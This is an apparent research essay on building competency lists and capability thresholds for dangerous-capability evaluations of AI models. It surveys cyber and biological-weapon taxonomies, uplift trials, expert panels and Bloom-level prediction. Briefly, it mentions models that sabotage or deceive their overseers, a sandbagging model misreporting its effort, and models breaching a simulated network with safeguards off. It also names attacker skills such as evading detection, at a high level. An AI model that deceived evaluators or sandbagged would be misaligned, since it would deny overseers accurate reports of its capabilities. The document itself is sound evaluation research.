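A stated success rate also lets evaluators work out how much testing they need. If attempts are independent, a model exactly at the 10% threshold would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so evaluators would need to see 29 failures in a row to rule the threshold out with 95% confidence. At the same 10% rate, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success, unless the early failures alerted the defenders.

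The paper offers this method as advice from practitioners and lists experimental validation as future work, so it's unclear whether two teams that followed the four steps would choose the same capabilities.

### Three tests of a good threshold

The paper also gives three criteria for the threshold. It should be reasonably convenient to measure, so an expert should be able to tell what a phrase like "high-school level" means for that capability. It should correspond strongly to the threat, with a justification for why a model at that level makes the harm more likely. It should also be easy to resolve, so experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has exceeded it. Experts can argue about the wording while they design the evaluation, but arguing about it after the results are in is far more harmful.

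Current thresholds tend to do best on the second test. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is closely tied to a threat, because a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems would plainly be dangerous. It is harder to decide whether a model has met this threshold, since two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether the systems were numerous or important enough.

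A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in two ways. The first is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. Experts could probably agree on whether that had happened, but only after months of very rapid progress, and OpenAI itself calls this a lagging indicator. The second is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would give an earlier warning but is much vaguer. A competency list for research scientists would help to define it.

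A role comparison passes the tests only if people share an understanding of the role. Two hospital pharmacists will broadly agree on what a newly qualified colleague can do, but no licensing body defines "mid-career research engineer", and engineers at different companies may do quite different work.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer could also set a risk threshold, the maximum acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, instead of choosing a level of skill. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds, because evaluators can more easily tell whether one has been crossed.

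Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model enables a particular kind of attack, and tests suggest that an attacker using the model would succeed 1 time in 500. With one attempt a year, the annual risk is about 1 in 500, which is over the limit, but with one attempt a decade it is about 1 in 5,000, which is well under. Whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends on how often people try, which no test of the model can measure.

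Stelling and colleagues nevertheless want companies to state the risk they will accept. Otherwise, a company sets its tolerance implicitly when it chooses safeguards, and outsiders can't easily see or criticise the choice. Outsiders can also easily tell when a company relaxes an explicit limit.

The two positions are compatible. A developer can state a risk limit, estimate how often people will attempt an attack, and calculate the level of capability that would breach the limit. Testers then only have to judge the capability. If new intelligence suggests attempts are becoming more common, the developer can lower the capability threshold and explain why. The estimate of attempts will still be very uncertain, but experts can argue about it before the test.

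Some thresholds combine capability with how people use a model. Anthropic's threshold for models that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results applies only to those that an organisation relies on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A competency list could cover a model's ability to deceive its overseers, but not how much access it has, which depends on the organisation.

### Starting from the job or from the attacker

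A competency document lists everything a good practitioner needs in a lawful role, whereas the Pattern Labs method starts from an attacker and identifies the few skills that person lacks. The two can therefore produce very different tests of the same subject.

The main argument for starting from the job is that the list will be more complete. Practitioners know the routine parts of their work, which a threat modeller who concentrates on the dramatic parts may leave out. Practitioners are also easier to survey than attackers, and a list of lawful work is easier to publish because it doesn't point to the step where attackers usually get stuck.

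Much of what makes someone a good practitioner is irrelevant to an attacker. A security tester has to explain findings to a client and avoid damaging the client's systems, but an attacker doesn't have to do either. If a test averages all the competencies, a model could score low because it is bad at the harmless ones. Attackers may also accept a lower success rate than any profession would, since one success in ten attempts could be enough for them.

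A list of skills for one competent practitioner also doesn't naturally account for scale. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, for example, covers models that remove bottlenecks to carrying out large numbers of attacks. Each attack might require only ordinary skill, and the danger would come from the model's ability to carry out thousands of them cheaply.

An attacker-first list avoids these problems and takes less work to test, but it relies on the evaluators' guess about what attackers lack, which varies from one attacker to another. The example's insiders don't need help learning about the network, but a criminal group on the other side of the world would. A list drawn up for insiders would therefore miss a model that was very good at learning about networks.

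The better starting point depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, it makes sense to start with the skill a would-be attacker lacks. If the concern is that a model will automate AI research, there may be no attacker. The danger is that ordinary research will happen too fast for anyone to oversee, so evaluators need a list of what researchers do.

For misuse, evaluators can use the threat model to select skills and the competency document to describe them. Here is how they might do this for the insiders in the Pattern Labs example, starting from a hypothetical competency list for professional security testers.

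| Competency | The insider's position | Use in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Already has it | Leave out |
| Knowledge of the organisation's systems | Already has it | Leave out |
| Researching a target from outside | Has little need of it | Leave out |
| Moving between systems inside a network | Lacks it | Test |
| Avoiding detection by standard security products | Lacks it | Test |
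| Reporting weaknesses to a client | Has no need of it | Leave out |

The threat model narrows the six competencies to two. The competency document then specifies what each one involves and at what level, such as whether the AI must follow a known procedure on a familiar kind of network or adapt to an unfamiliar one. If the evaluators later worry about outside criminals, they can keep the same document and change the selection to include knowledge of the organisation's systems and research on the target.

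This combination still depends on the threat model being right. Evaluators could partly guard against errors in it by occasionally testing every skill on the list and looking for unexpected strengths. That would cost more, and it would not help with an attack that uses skills no profession has listed.

Some evaluators would object to fixing any list in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped committing to prespecified evaluations and instead required an argument that its models were far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and it found that its most accurate tests changed often. These are good reasons not to fix the test questions, but weaker reasons not to fix the competencies. A security tester will probably always need to avoid detection, even as detection products change.

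### Precursory capabilities

Developers with different threat models will select different skills, which makes their results hard to compare. In 2024, Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix, who work on AI governance, proposed a common list based on precursory capabilities, the skills without which a harmful act is impossible. Developers would break each dangerous capability down into these skills and report each one to government AI safety institutes when a model acquired it, long before any model could carry out the whole act.

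If an act requires three skills and a model lacks one, the model can't complete the act alone, however good it is at the other two. Evaluators could agree on that without first agreeing on who the attacker is. A list of the required skills would also give early warning, because a model with two of the three is closer to the threshold than a model with none.

Many of the skills that a harmful act requires are harmless and common. Almost any technical attack, for example, requires reading technical documents, which nearly every current model can do. Testing for that skill would not help a developer identify which models are more dangerous, even though the attack requires it. A useful list would include only skills that are both necessary for the act and scarce.

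There may also be several routes to the same harm. If one route requires skills A and B and another requires C and D, no single skill is necessary, and a model that lacks A could still cause the harm through the second route. Evaluators would have to list the necessary skills for each route, and they could never be sure they had found every route.

A developer worried about misuse would also have to show that the model's likely user could not supply the missing skill. This still requires a threat model, but it could build on the common list. Each developer would test the same precursory capabilities and then mark the ones that its assumed attackers lack.

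### Skill or uplift

Even with a well-chosen list of skills, tests measure what a model can do, while the harm from misuse depends on what people can do with its help. Users may not think to ask for an answer the model could give, or they may misunderstand it or lack the manual skill to act on it. Some therefore argue that a misuse threshold should rest on measured uplift. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group access to the model and another group only existing tools, and compare how well the two perform on a safe proxy task.

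The thresholds for weapons already tend to use a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI counts only help beyond what a novice could get from the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A control group today would therefore have to work without newer AI tools, including those built into search engines.

Measuring uplift against the tools of a fixed year shows the cumulative effect of successive models, which a moving baseline would hide. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a proxy task with the old tools, and each new model raises the figure by four percentage points. A developer that compared each model with the previous one would measure an uplift of only four points each time. Against the original 10%, the third model gives an uplift of 12 points and the fifth gives 20. But a fixed baseline can also make a developer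 look responsible for help that attackers could already get from a competitor's model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* distinguishes a system's absolute risk from its marginal risk, which is the increase over what other technology already allows, and advises evaluators to choose which to measure before they design the tests.

The usual objection to uplift trials is that they are slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, at the conventional 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% would still take about 60 in each. If the task takes several weeks in a laboratory, the developer may have a newer model before the trial ends. OpenAI says its increasingly frequent releases are one reason to rely on evaluations it can run quickly and at scale, with occasional deeper studies to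 check them.

A developer could run an uplift trial on one model, record that model's scores on the list of competencies, and then use the scores to decide when a later model needs a new trial. Low scores on the skills an attacker lacks would be fairly good evidence of low uplift, provided the testers had elicited the model's best performance. High scores would be weaker evidence of high uplift, because people might still fail to use the model's help. Since missing a dangerous model could lead to serious harm, a developer could reasonably add safeguards based on high scores alone, then use the trial to decide whether to remove them.

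Uplift is also the wrong measure for a model that acts alone. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold concerns attacks without human intervention, so a trial would have no users to compare with and without the model. Testers have to measure the model's own skills instead.

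## Competency lists already built for testing AI

Several groups have already written lists of skills for testing AI, though few call the result a competency document. To write one, a professional body normally reviews the literature, convenes a panel, measures how much its members agree, assigns levels and, for an exam, sets a cut score. A list for psychiatry follows this process most closely, and it describes skills that a developer wants a model to have. The lists for cyberattacks and biological weapons matter more for capability thresholds but follow much less of the process.

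### Interviewing psychiatric patients

A psychiatric intake is a patient's first interview, in which a clinician takes a history, considers possible diagnoses and plans the next steps. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's smaller models to conduct these interviews in text. The model practised on simulated patients, and a larger model graded each conversation. The team needed a list of situations the model had to handle safely, including some specific to AI, such as a patient who comes to prefer the chatbot to other people.

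They reviewed research on harm caused by therapy, reports of AI incidents and existing clinical frameworks, and drafted 20 competencies in four groups. Each one is the ability to handle a particular situation, for example to recognise a crisis that the patient only hints at. Fourteen experts from eight institutions then rated every competency for relevance, clarity and distinctiveness.

Only 12 of the 20 competencies reached consensus in the first round. In response to the experts' comments, the team removed two competencies, merged two, revised eight and added five, which left 22. Eleven experts completed the second round, so a competency needed approval from at least nine of them to reach the required content validity index of 0.80. Eighteen competencies met that threshold, and the team dropped the other four.

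The experts' comments changed the list considerably and led to a fifth group, on the limits of what the AI should take on, that the literature review had not produced. This is better than McCarthy and colleagues' experience with care homes would suggest, since they thought a Delphi study was poor at producing new ideas. But three of the 14 experts did not return for the second round, and if they were the more critical ones, agreement would look higher than it was. The team also invited the panellists to become co-authors, so those who approved the list share credit for it.

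A second panel worked on a companion list of clinical safety risks. Schmidgall and colleagues drew the candidates mainly from five existing patient-safety frameworks, and 16 clinicians rated them in the first round and 13 in the second. The team had fixed its decision rules in advance, though few of the nursing studies reviewed by Furtado and colleagues reported doing so. Under those rules, the team made six mergers, four rewordings and two additions. The final list has 21 risks, each supported by at least 11 of the 13 clinicians. Most of the items describe what a patient might do, such as understating a serious symptom, so a test designer still has to work out what a competent response would be.

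The team wrote 256 test scenarios from the two lists. In each, a simulated patient hides a crisis, invents symptoms, refuses care or pushes the model to overstep its role. Each scenario has a checklist of what the model should have noticed and done. The team also used the risk list to shape the training, but kept the test scenarios out of it. An AI grader recorded how often the model made three kinds of serious mistake.

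| Mistake | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a treatment that was unsafe for the patient | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed a warning sign of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Failed to send a patient in crisis to urgent care | 30.5% | 12.9% |

The model clearly became safer, but it's hard to know how much the lists contributed, because the study only compared the model before and after training and didn't include a version trained without the lists.

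The results are also weak evidence about individual competencies. The two lists have 39 items in total, so 256 scenarios come to fewer than seven per item on average. A model that handled all seven scenarios for an item correctly could still fail about a third of the time, because a model with a 35% failure rate has a 5% chance of getting seven out of seven right. A developer who wanted to rule out one dangerous skill on a list this long would need to test it far more times.

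Neither list has levels. The scenarios come in four tiers of difficulty, from "easy" to "edge", but nobody set a cut score or decided which tier a competent system must manage. Schmidgall and colleagues concluded from the results as a whole that the model still failed too often to work without a clinician.

Simulation would also make a cut score difficult to interpret. For 60 ordinary intake scenarios, the team compared interviews in which psychiatrists played the patients with interviews in which the patients were simulated. The same AI grader scored the trained model 0.23 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the patient was simulated. Other psychiatrists read the transcripts of the interviews with human-played patients and rated the trained model above the untrained one in 46 of the 60 pairs. The simulated interviews therefore ranked the two models correctly but were a poor guide to how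 much better the trained one was. A model could easily pass a cut score with simulated patients and miss it with human ones. Dangerous-capability evaluations depend even more on proxies, so a panel setting a cut score for one would have to judge the proxy task and the real task separately.

### Irregular's list of cyber skills

*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* is the taxonomy that the security company Irregular uses for its own tests of AI models. The April 2025 version has three parts: capabilities, domains and strengths. Irregular also published *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* under the name Pattern Labs.

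A capability is the ability to apply security knowledge to achieve a goal. The five main capabilities are gathering intelligence, developing tools, using tools, staying hidden and gaining access to a system. Each has sub-capabilities and examples of possible test items.

A domain is the setting in which someone uses a capability, such as mobile phones, industrial equipment or a long-running operation inside a company's network. Irregular separates domains from capabilities because the same capability can require different work in different domains. For example, learning about a network from the internet has little in common with learning about it from a computer inside it. A professional list can usually leave out the setting because the job implies it. An AI model's score on a capability in one domain may not carry over to another, so a test blueprint would need a row for each combination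 of capability and domain that matters.

The third part lists "cyber-strengths", which are unusual advantages that let an attacker strike many more targets or break into well-defended ones. Some are skills, such as defeating common forms of encryption, and others are types of access, such as having a major software company's internal documents. Evaluators can test a model for the skills, but access depends on who is using the model and what they have already stolen.

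Irregular leaves out general abilities, even those that matter a great deal in an attack. Coding is the main example. The company argues that once general abilities are included, there is no clear place to stop, since a hacker also needs to read English. It adds that practical security tasks already test coding indirectly, and that other evaluators give it plenty of attention.

The taxonomy also omits planning and coordinating a long operation, for the similar reason that they aren't specific to cybersecurity. This omission is more serious because someone who used the taxonomy as a complete list of dangerous skills could miss a model that had become much more dangerous by getting better at planning. Planning is essential for the unaided attacks that OpenAI's Critical threshold covers. Irregular does acknowledge that weak planning often holds AI systems back, and it monitors planning in its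 evaluations.

The taxonomy also doesn't mention a literature review or an expert panel. Irregular describes its choices as its own view of what matters, and warns that the entries below the five main capabilities are only notable examples. The taxonomy has no levels or cut score. The staff who wrote it test AI models for a living, so the list is probably sensible, but outsiders can't tell whether other experts would have chosen the same five capabilities.

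### Cybersecurity jobs as a starting point

The NICE framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the tasks that cybersecurity workers do and the knowledge, skills and abilities those tasks require. Teachers use it to design courses. *Bridging Cybersecurity Practice and Law* (2025), for example, describes a curriculum of practical scenarios that its designers matched to the framework's statements.

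No published AI test appears to be built on NICE, which is surprising, because the framework would save evaluators much of the drafting. Since it lists tasks separately from knowledge, evaluators could also turn the task statements into practical exercises and use the knowledge statements to work out why a model failed one. They would still have to remove the parts that matter only in a lawful job.

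The nearest equivalent is a benchmark from China. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) merges three online guides to becoming a security professional into a list of 345 "knowledge points". Two of the guides come from a popular website that its users help to write, and the third comes from online hacking and coding communities. A guide's popularity shows that learners find it useful, but that isn't the same as a panel agreeing that every item is necessary.

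Two practitioners labelled each point as factual, conceptual or procedural knowledge, three of the four kinds in the revised Bloom's taxonomy, and a more senior expert settled their disagreements. The labels determined the type of question. An AI model wrote the questions, and people spent 772 hours checking and correcting them, which produced 11,050 multiple-choice items.

The best of 12 models answered 85% of the questions correctly, but these were older models such as GPT-4o, so the score is weak evidence of what current systems know. Wang and colleagues found the largest gaps in procedural knowledge, particularly in specialised tools and rarely used commands. Even the procedural questions are multiple choice, so a correct answer shows only that a model "knows how", in the terms of Miller's pyramid. Irregular avoids this problem by testing practical skill.

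Wang and colleagues checked whether the items on the list affect performance, which professional bodies rarely do. They gave models knowledge the models had lacked and retested them on three existing benchmarks of security tasks. In the best case, this corrected 84% of the answers a model had got wrong. Some improvement was likely, since relevant information helps almost anyone answer a question, but the result is still better evidence than a panel's vote that the listed knowledge matters.

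They also compared the models' knowledge with the requirements of six real jobs, including an intelligence analyst at Google and a privacy engineer at Amazon. Different models suited different jobs, and no model met all the requirements of any job. The comparison comes close to a standard for a role, but it covers only lawful jobs and doesn't indicate how much of an attacker's work a model could do.

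### The AI Security Institute's four levels

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, starts from levels of expertise instead of a list of competencies. It sorts its cyber tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an apprentice task typically requires less than a year of experience and an expert task at least ten years.

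These levels suit a capability threshold better than Bloom's do, because they indicate how skilled a person would need to be to do the same work as the model. A policymaker can understand what it means for a model to move from apprentice to expert tasks. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that models completed apprentice tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and that it had tested the first model able to complete expert tasks. The institute used the same four levels in 2026 to report results for Claude Mythos Preview.

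But years of experience are a rough measure of skill. Someone who has defended networks for ten years may be unable to do a task that a talented student of software flaws finds easy. The AI Security Institute also measures how long tasks take human experts, which it considers more objective than other measures of difficulty. However, experts differ in speed, and the institute has only a few human times for its six longest tasks, so the scale is least certain at the top, where the most serious thresholds lie.

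The top level, "Expert", may also be too broad to describe the strongest models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built as part of a harder series, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. With their safeguards off and no human help, both models broke into the network in every completed run and found routes the designers had not planted. "Expert" doesn't distinguish a model that can do this from one that solves a single expert puzzle. Finding a route through a whole network also requires the kind of planning that Irregular's taxonomy leaves out.

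The institute reports average success rates at each level but sets no pass mark, so readers have to decide whether a model that completes half of the apprentice tasks is as good as an apprentice.

### Biological weapons

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a preliminary taxonomy for biology with input from its member companies and outside experts. It classifies tests rather than skills, by method and by the knowledge or ability tested. The method may be a benchmark, an exercise in which experts try to misuse the model, or a controlled study of how much the model helps people. A test may cover scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge, or the ability to automate laboratory and other processes. Drawing on earlier research, the forum subdivides hazardous knowledge by the stages of creating a weapon.

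A developer could use this grid to notice that all its biology tests measure knowledge and none measure automation. But the categories are much too broad to define a threshold, since "scientific reasoning" covers the work of both a student and a Nobel laureate. The forum describes the taxonomy as an attempt to build a preliminary consensus, but it does not report how far the experts agreed.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, by Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), gives a more detailed list. They wanted to describe everything an attacker would have to do to use a bacterial weapon, including the parts that involve no biology. They drafted an outline from the literature and their own experience, and ten biosecurity experts criticised it. The resulting outline has nine categories divided into 27 elements. The same experts broke the elements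 down into tasks, and the team removed duplicates, leaving 117.

The experts marked each task as either essential to an attack or helpful but not necessary, which is close to the question Lawshe asked. But Ackerman and colleagues don't report how many experts chose each answer. Ayre and Scally calculated that a panel of ten needs nine "essential" votes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Each expert began with the elements they knew best, so some labels may reflect only one or two people's opinions.

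The experts also noted whether a task applied to every kind of attack or only to some, and how much they thought an AI model could help with it. In the next stage, seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training wrote questions an attacker might ask. At least three people worked on each task, and at least five worked on each task where the experts had expected AI to help extensively.

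Including non-experts was a good decision because a specialist may not think of the questions that the novices described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds would ask. However, several of the non-experts studied terrorism or related subjects, so they may have known more than an ordinary novice.

The writers produced 2,991 questions, and the team cut them to 1,361 by removing questions that were easy to answer without AI, merging duplicates and setting aside questions about terrorism in general. Leaving out the general terrorism questions resembles Irregular's decision to leave out general skills. If every specialist list excludes general abilities, a developer who combined the lists would still have no test of planning unless someone wrote a separate list for it.

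*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage, in which the team collected more than 7,000 possible test items from writers working online, people playing the part of attackers, and existing benchmarks. The team then removed duplicates, checked whether each item could reveal uplift and reviewed quality, which left 1,010 items.

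The planned uplift check was to drop any item that people could already answer with ordinary search tools. This is much cheaper than running an uplift trial for every new model, but it can't fully replace one, and search tools will keep improving.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, then tested one model on the items. People graded the answers, and the team analysed the risk along several dimensions to find where the model would help an attacker most. A developer can use this analysis to decide which safeguards to work on first, but it does not by itself show whether the model has reached a threshold such as OpenAI's "High".

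The list's main weakness, which its authors acknowledge, is that the experts had to reason from past cases. As far as the team knows, nobody involved had ever planned or carried out a biological attack. The team also restricts the full list of tasks to vetted users because it could guide attackers. This precaution is sensible, but it means fewer people can find mistakes.

Other biology researchers have worked more on the tests than on the competency list. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends that the tasks in a benchmark correspond to successive steps towards harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole sequence. It also calls for precisely specified human baselines. These would give a panel a much better basis for setting a cut score, because they would show how novices and specialists had performed on the same tasks.

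*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory to existing biology benchmarks and found that many of the tasks were no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be more relevant to real-world risk.

### AI research

AI research is another area that developers commonly test, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A company that surveyed its own researchers to draft a list could also draw on its job descriptions, much as Wang and colleagues used real cybersecurity jobs. These tend to name tools and qualifications, though, and may barely mention work such as deciding when to abandon a failing experiment.

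Irregular leaves out general abilities, but the drafters could not. Coding and planning are a large part of a research engineer's job, so a list without them would describe very little of it.

### The steps that are most often missing

The table compares the lists on the five steps. "None found" means that the published descriptions give no sign of the step.

| List | Literature review | Panel | Measure of agreement | Levels | Cut score |
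|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and colleagues, competencies | Yes | 14 experts, then 11 | Content validity index of at least 0.80 | For test scenarios only | None found |
| Schmidgall and colleagues, safety risks | Yes, mainly five safety frameworks | 16 clinicians, then 13 | Content validity index, lowest 0.85 | For test scenarios only | None found |
| Irregular, cyber | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
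| Wang and colleagues, cyber | Three online guides | Three practitioners, for labelling only | None found | Kinds of knowledge only | None found |
| AI Security Institute, cyber | None found | None found | None found | Four, by experience | None found |
| Frontier Model Forum, biology | Some earlier research | Company and outside experts | None found | None found | None found |
| Ackerman and colleagues, biology | Yes | 10 experts | None found | Essential or helpful | None found |

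None of the lists includes a cut score. Developers partly manage without one by comparing models. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower than an older one it has already judged safe enough to release. The older model's score works much like a cut score, except that it depends on which models came first. The comparison is useful for a small or cheap model. Developers can't use it to clear a model that is more capable than any before it, which is when they most need to know where the threshold lies.

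The next most common omission is a measure of expert agreement, which only the psychiatric lists include. It would be much easier to add than a cut score. Ackerman and colleagues' experts had already sorted the tasks into essential and helpful, so asking all ten to vote on every task and publishing the totals would have taken little extra work. The team could have listed the tasks by number to avoid revealing them.

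## Whether taxonomy levels predict what AI models can do

A developer could state a capability threshold as a Bloom level, for example by adding safeguards once a model can "analyse" problems in a dangerous field. That would be useful only if a model that succeeds at one level usually succeeds at the levels below it and fails at the levels above. The evidence that people follow such an order is weak. In a study of 15 language models, Bloom's levels predicted success on unfamiliar questions only a little better than chance, while a more detailed set of scales did much better.

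### How ADeLe rates a question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced those scales under the name ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The scales rate what a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven of the 18 cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. These affect difficulty because a model may have seen a common question in training, and because ten simple additions marked as one item are harder than a single addition, although they require no more skill at arithmetic. A separate figure, from 0 to 100, measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

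Each scale runs from 0 to 5, and level 5 includes everything harder. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. A logic puzzle about which As are Bs might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other people's minds.

Each step up the scale is meant to make a question about ten times harder, judged by how many people could answer it. A question at level L is one that a random group of 10^L people would have at least a 95% chance of getting right, if one correct answer from anyone in the group is enough. If p is the share of people who can answer it, then:

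1 − (1 − p)^(10^L) ≥ 0.95

For level 3, the group has 1,000 people and p must be at least 0.003, so about three of them could answer the hardest questions at that level. For level 4, the figure would be three in 10,000.

Nobody gave the questions to groups of that size. Zhou and colleagues set the steps of the knowledge scales partly from statistics on how many people reach each stage of education, then applied the tenfold rule to the other scales as a rule of thumb. Level 5 in logical reasoning may therefore be much rarer or much more common than level 5 in natural science.

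### How the ratings are made and checked

The AI model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. For each scale, it received a rubric that described every level and gave three example questions per level. It reasoned step by step before choosing a level.

Five members of the research team checked a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. The team calls this the Delphi method, but it was a meeting of colleagues with no anonymous rounds.

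The team measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the variance of the ratings with the variance that random ratings would have:

r_WG = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random ratings)

Agreement between GPT-4o and the ratings people settled on averaged 0.86, and researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 as good. But an average of 0.86 is possible even if the raters often differ by one level, which is meant to represent a tenfold difference in difficulty. On a six-level scale, random ratings have a variance of 2.92, and two raters who always differ by one level have a variance of only 0.5, so they would score 0.83. Such errors matter little across thousands of questions but could matter a great deal if a developer rated only a few dozen dangerous tasks.

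The ratings don't depend much on the choice of GPT-4o. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise with another large model, DeepSeek-V3, its agreement with the human raters averaged 0.83, compared with 0.74 for a much smaller model.

### From ratings to an ability profile

A question that requires a lot of chemistry may also require a lot of logic, so a model could fail it for either reason. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues take one scale at a time. At each level, they keep only the questions whose level on every other scale is no higher. They calculate how often the model succeeds at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability on the scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its abilities on all 18 scales make up its profile.

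Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower its average below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Estimates from item response theory depend on which other models took the test, but an ADeLe profile depends only on one model's answers. A developer's threshold would therefore not move when a competitor released a new model.

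A threshold needs a scale on which higher levels are harder for models, and most of these scales meet that requirement. Zhou and colleagues examined each scale using the questions on which it had the highest rating, or tied for it. Models succeeded less often as the level rose on every scale except spatial reasoning. The relationship was weak for knowledge of social science, everyday knowledge and understanding other minds. The benchmarks contained few demanding questions of some of these kinds, which may explain the weak relationship more than any fault in the scales does.

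The profiles also show that models improve unevenly, which a single Bloom level could not express. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics. More surprisingly, they were also better at questions about other people's beliefs, although there were only about 300 of these questions.

### How well Bloom's levels predicted success

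The supplement to the *Nature* paper reports the comparison with Bloom's taxonomy. GPT-4o assigned each question a Bloom level. Zhou and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict from that level alone whether each of the 15 language models would answer correctly. They did the same with the ADeLe ratings and several other descriptions of the questions.

The predictions were scored by AUROC, the probability that a question the language model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate language models.

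| Information used to predict success | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom level | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom level and difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| All the ADeLe ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |

(The supplement's captions for the baselines appear to swap the last two columns. The order here follows the main results, in which ADeLe scored 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.)

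As a predictor of whether a language model would succeed on familiar tasks, Bloom level scored 0.659. It would have scored close to 1 if each model had succeeded on everything up to some level and failed on everything above it. On new benchmarks, it did no better than chance for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 (0.502) and for three of the four DeepSeek reasoning models (0.493 to 0.499). This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to state a threshold as a Bloom level, because leading models now generally reason before they answer.

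A single overall difficulty rating beat the Bloom level in all three tests, so the fact that Bloom's taxonomy supplies one number per question and ADeLe supplies 19 does not fully explain Bloom's weaker results. GPT-4o produced the difficulty rating when asked how difficult each item was on a scale from 1 to 5. The three ratings for unusualness, length and guessability also beat the Bloom level in all three tests, although they do not measure the kind of thinking involved. Bloom's levels do carry some information, since adding them to the difficulty rating raised the score on new tasks from 0.704 to 0.748.

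The choice of questions may have biased the results against Bloom's taxonomy. The team left out benchmarks on which GPT-4-level models scored 75% or more, which probably removed many simple recall questions. If most of the remaining questions were at similar Bloom levels, the levels could not have predicted much.

However, the statistical model could use any pattern it found, including success that rose with the Bloom level, so a score above 0.5 is not evidence that the levels are in the right order. The supplement also reports results for a simple formula that assumes success falls as the level rises. It scored 0.70 with Bloom's levels and 0.76 with ADeLe's. The formula also appears to take guessability into account, which may explain part of the 0.70.

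ADeLe's advantage over the one-number difficulty rating shrank to about 0.05 on new benchmarks. A developer who wanted a rough warning could get much of the benefit by rating how hard each task is, but a single rating would not show which ability a model lacked.

### Studies that sort tasks by Bloom level

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models' ratings of their own answers predicted mistakes. Twelve models each completed 38 tasks, then rated their answers for confidence, effort, ability and several other qualities. Three other AI models sorted the tasks by Bloom level and in four other ways, with moderate agreement (an average kappa of 0.57).

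A model's rating of its own effort was usually the best predictor of mistakes on tasks that required complex reasoning, while its ratings of confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on tasks that mainly required recall. Mistakes were easier to predict on factual recall tasks than on tasks that required several steps of reasoning. They were also easier to predict on tasks labelled "evaluate", which is near the top of Bloom's taxonomy, so predictability did not decline steadily from the lowest level to the highest.

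These results measure how predictable a model's mistakes are, not how many it makes. A model that always failed at "create" tasks would be perfectly predictable. Only one of the 38 tasks was at the "remember" level, which is too few to test the bottom of the order. Self-ratings would also be risky evidence in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a sandbagging model could misreport its effort along with its answers.

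Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, built the link between Bloom level and difficulty into their questions. Their system uses AI models to write multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance, and it allows only certain combinations of the two:

| Bloom level | Difficulty allowed |
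|---|---|
| Remember | Easy |
| Understand | Easy or medium |
| Apply | Easy, medium or hard |
| Analyse, evaluate or create | Medium or hard |

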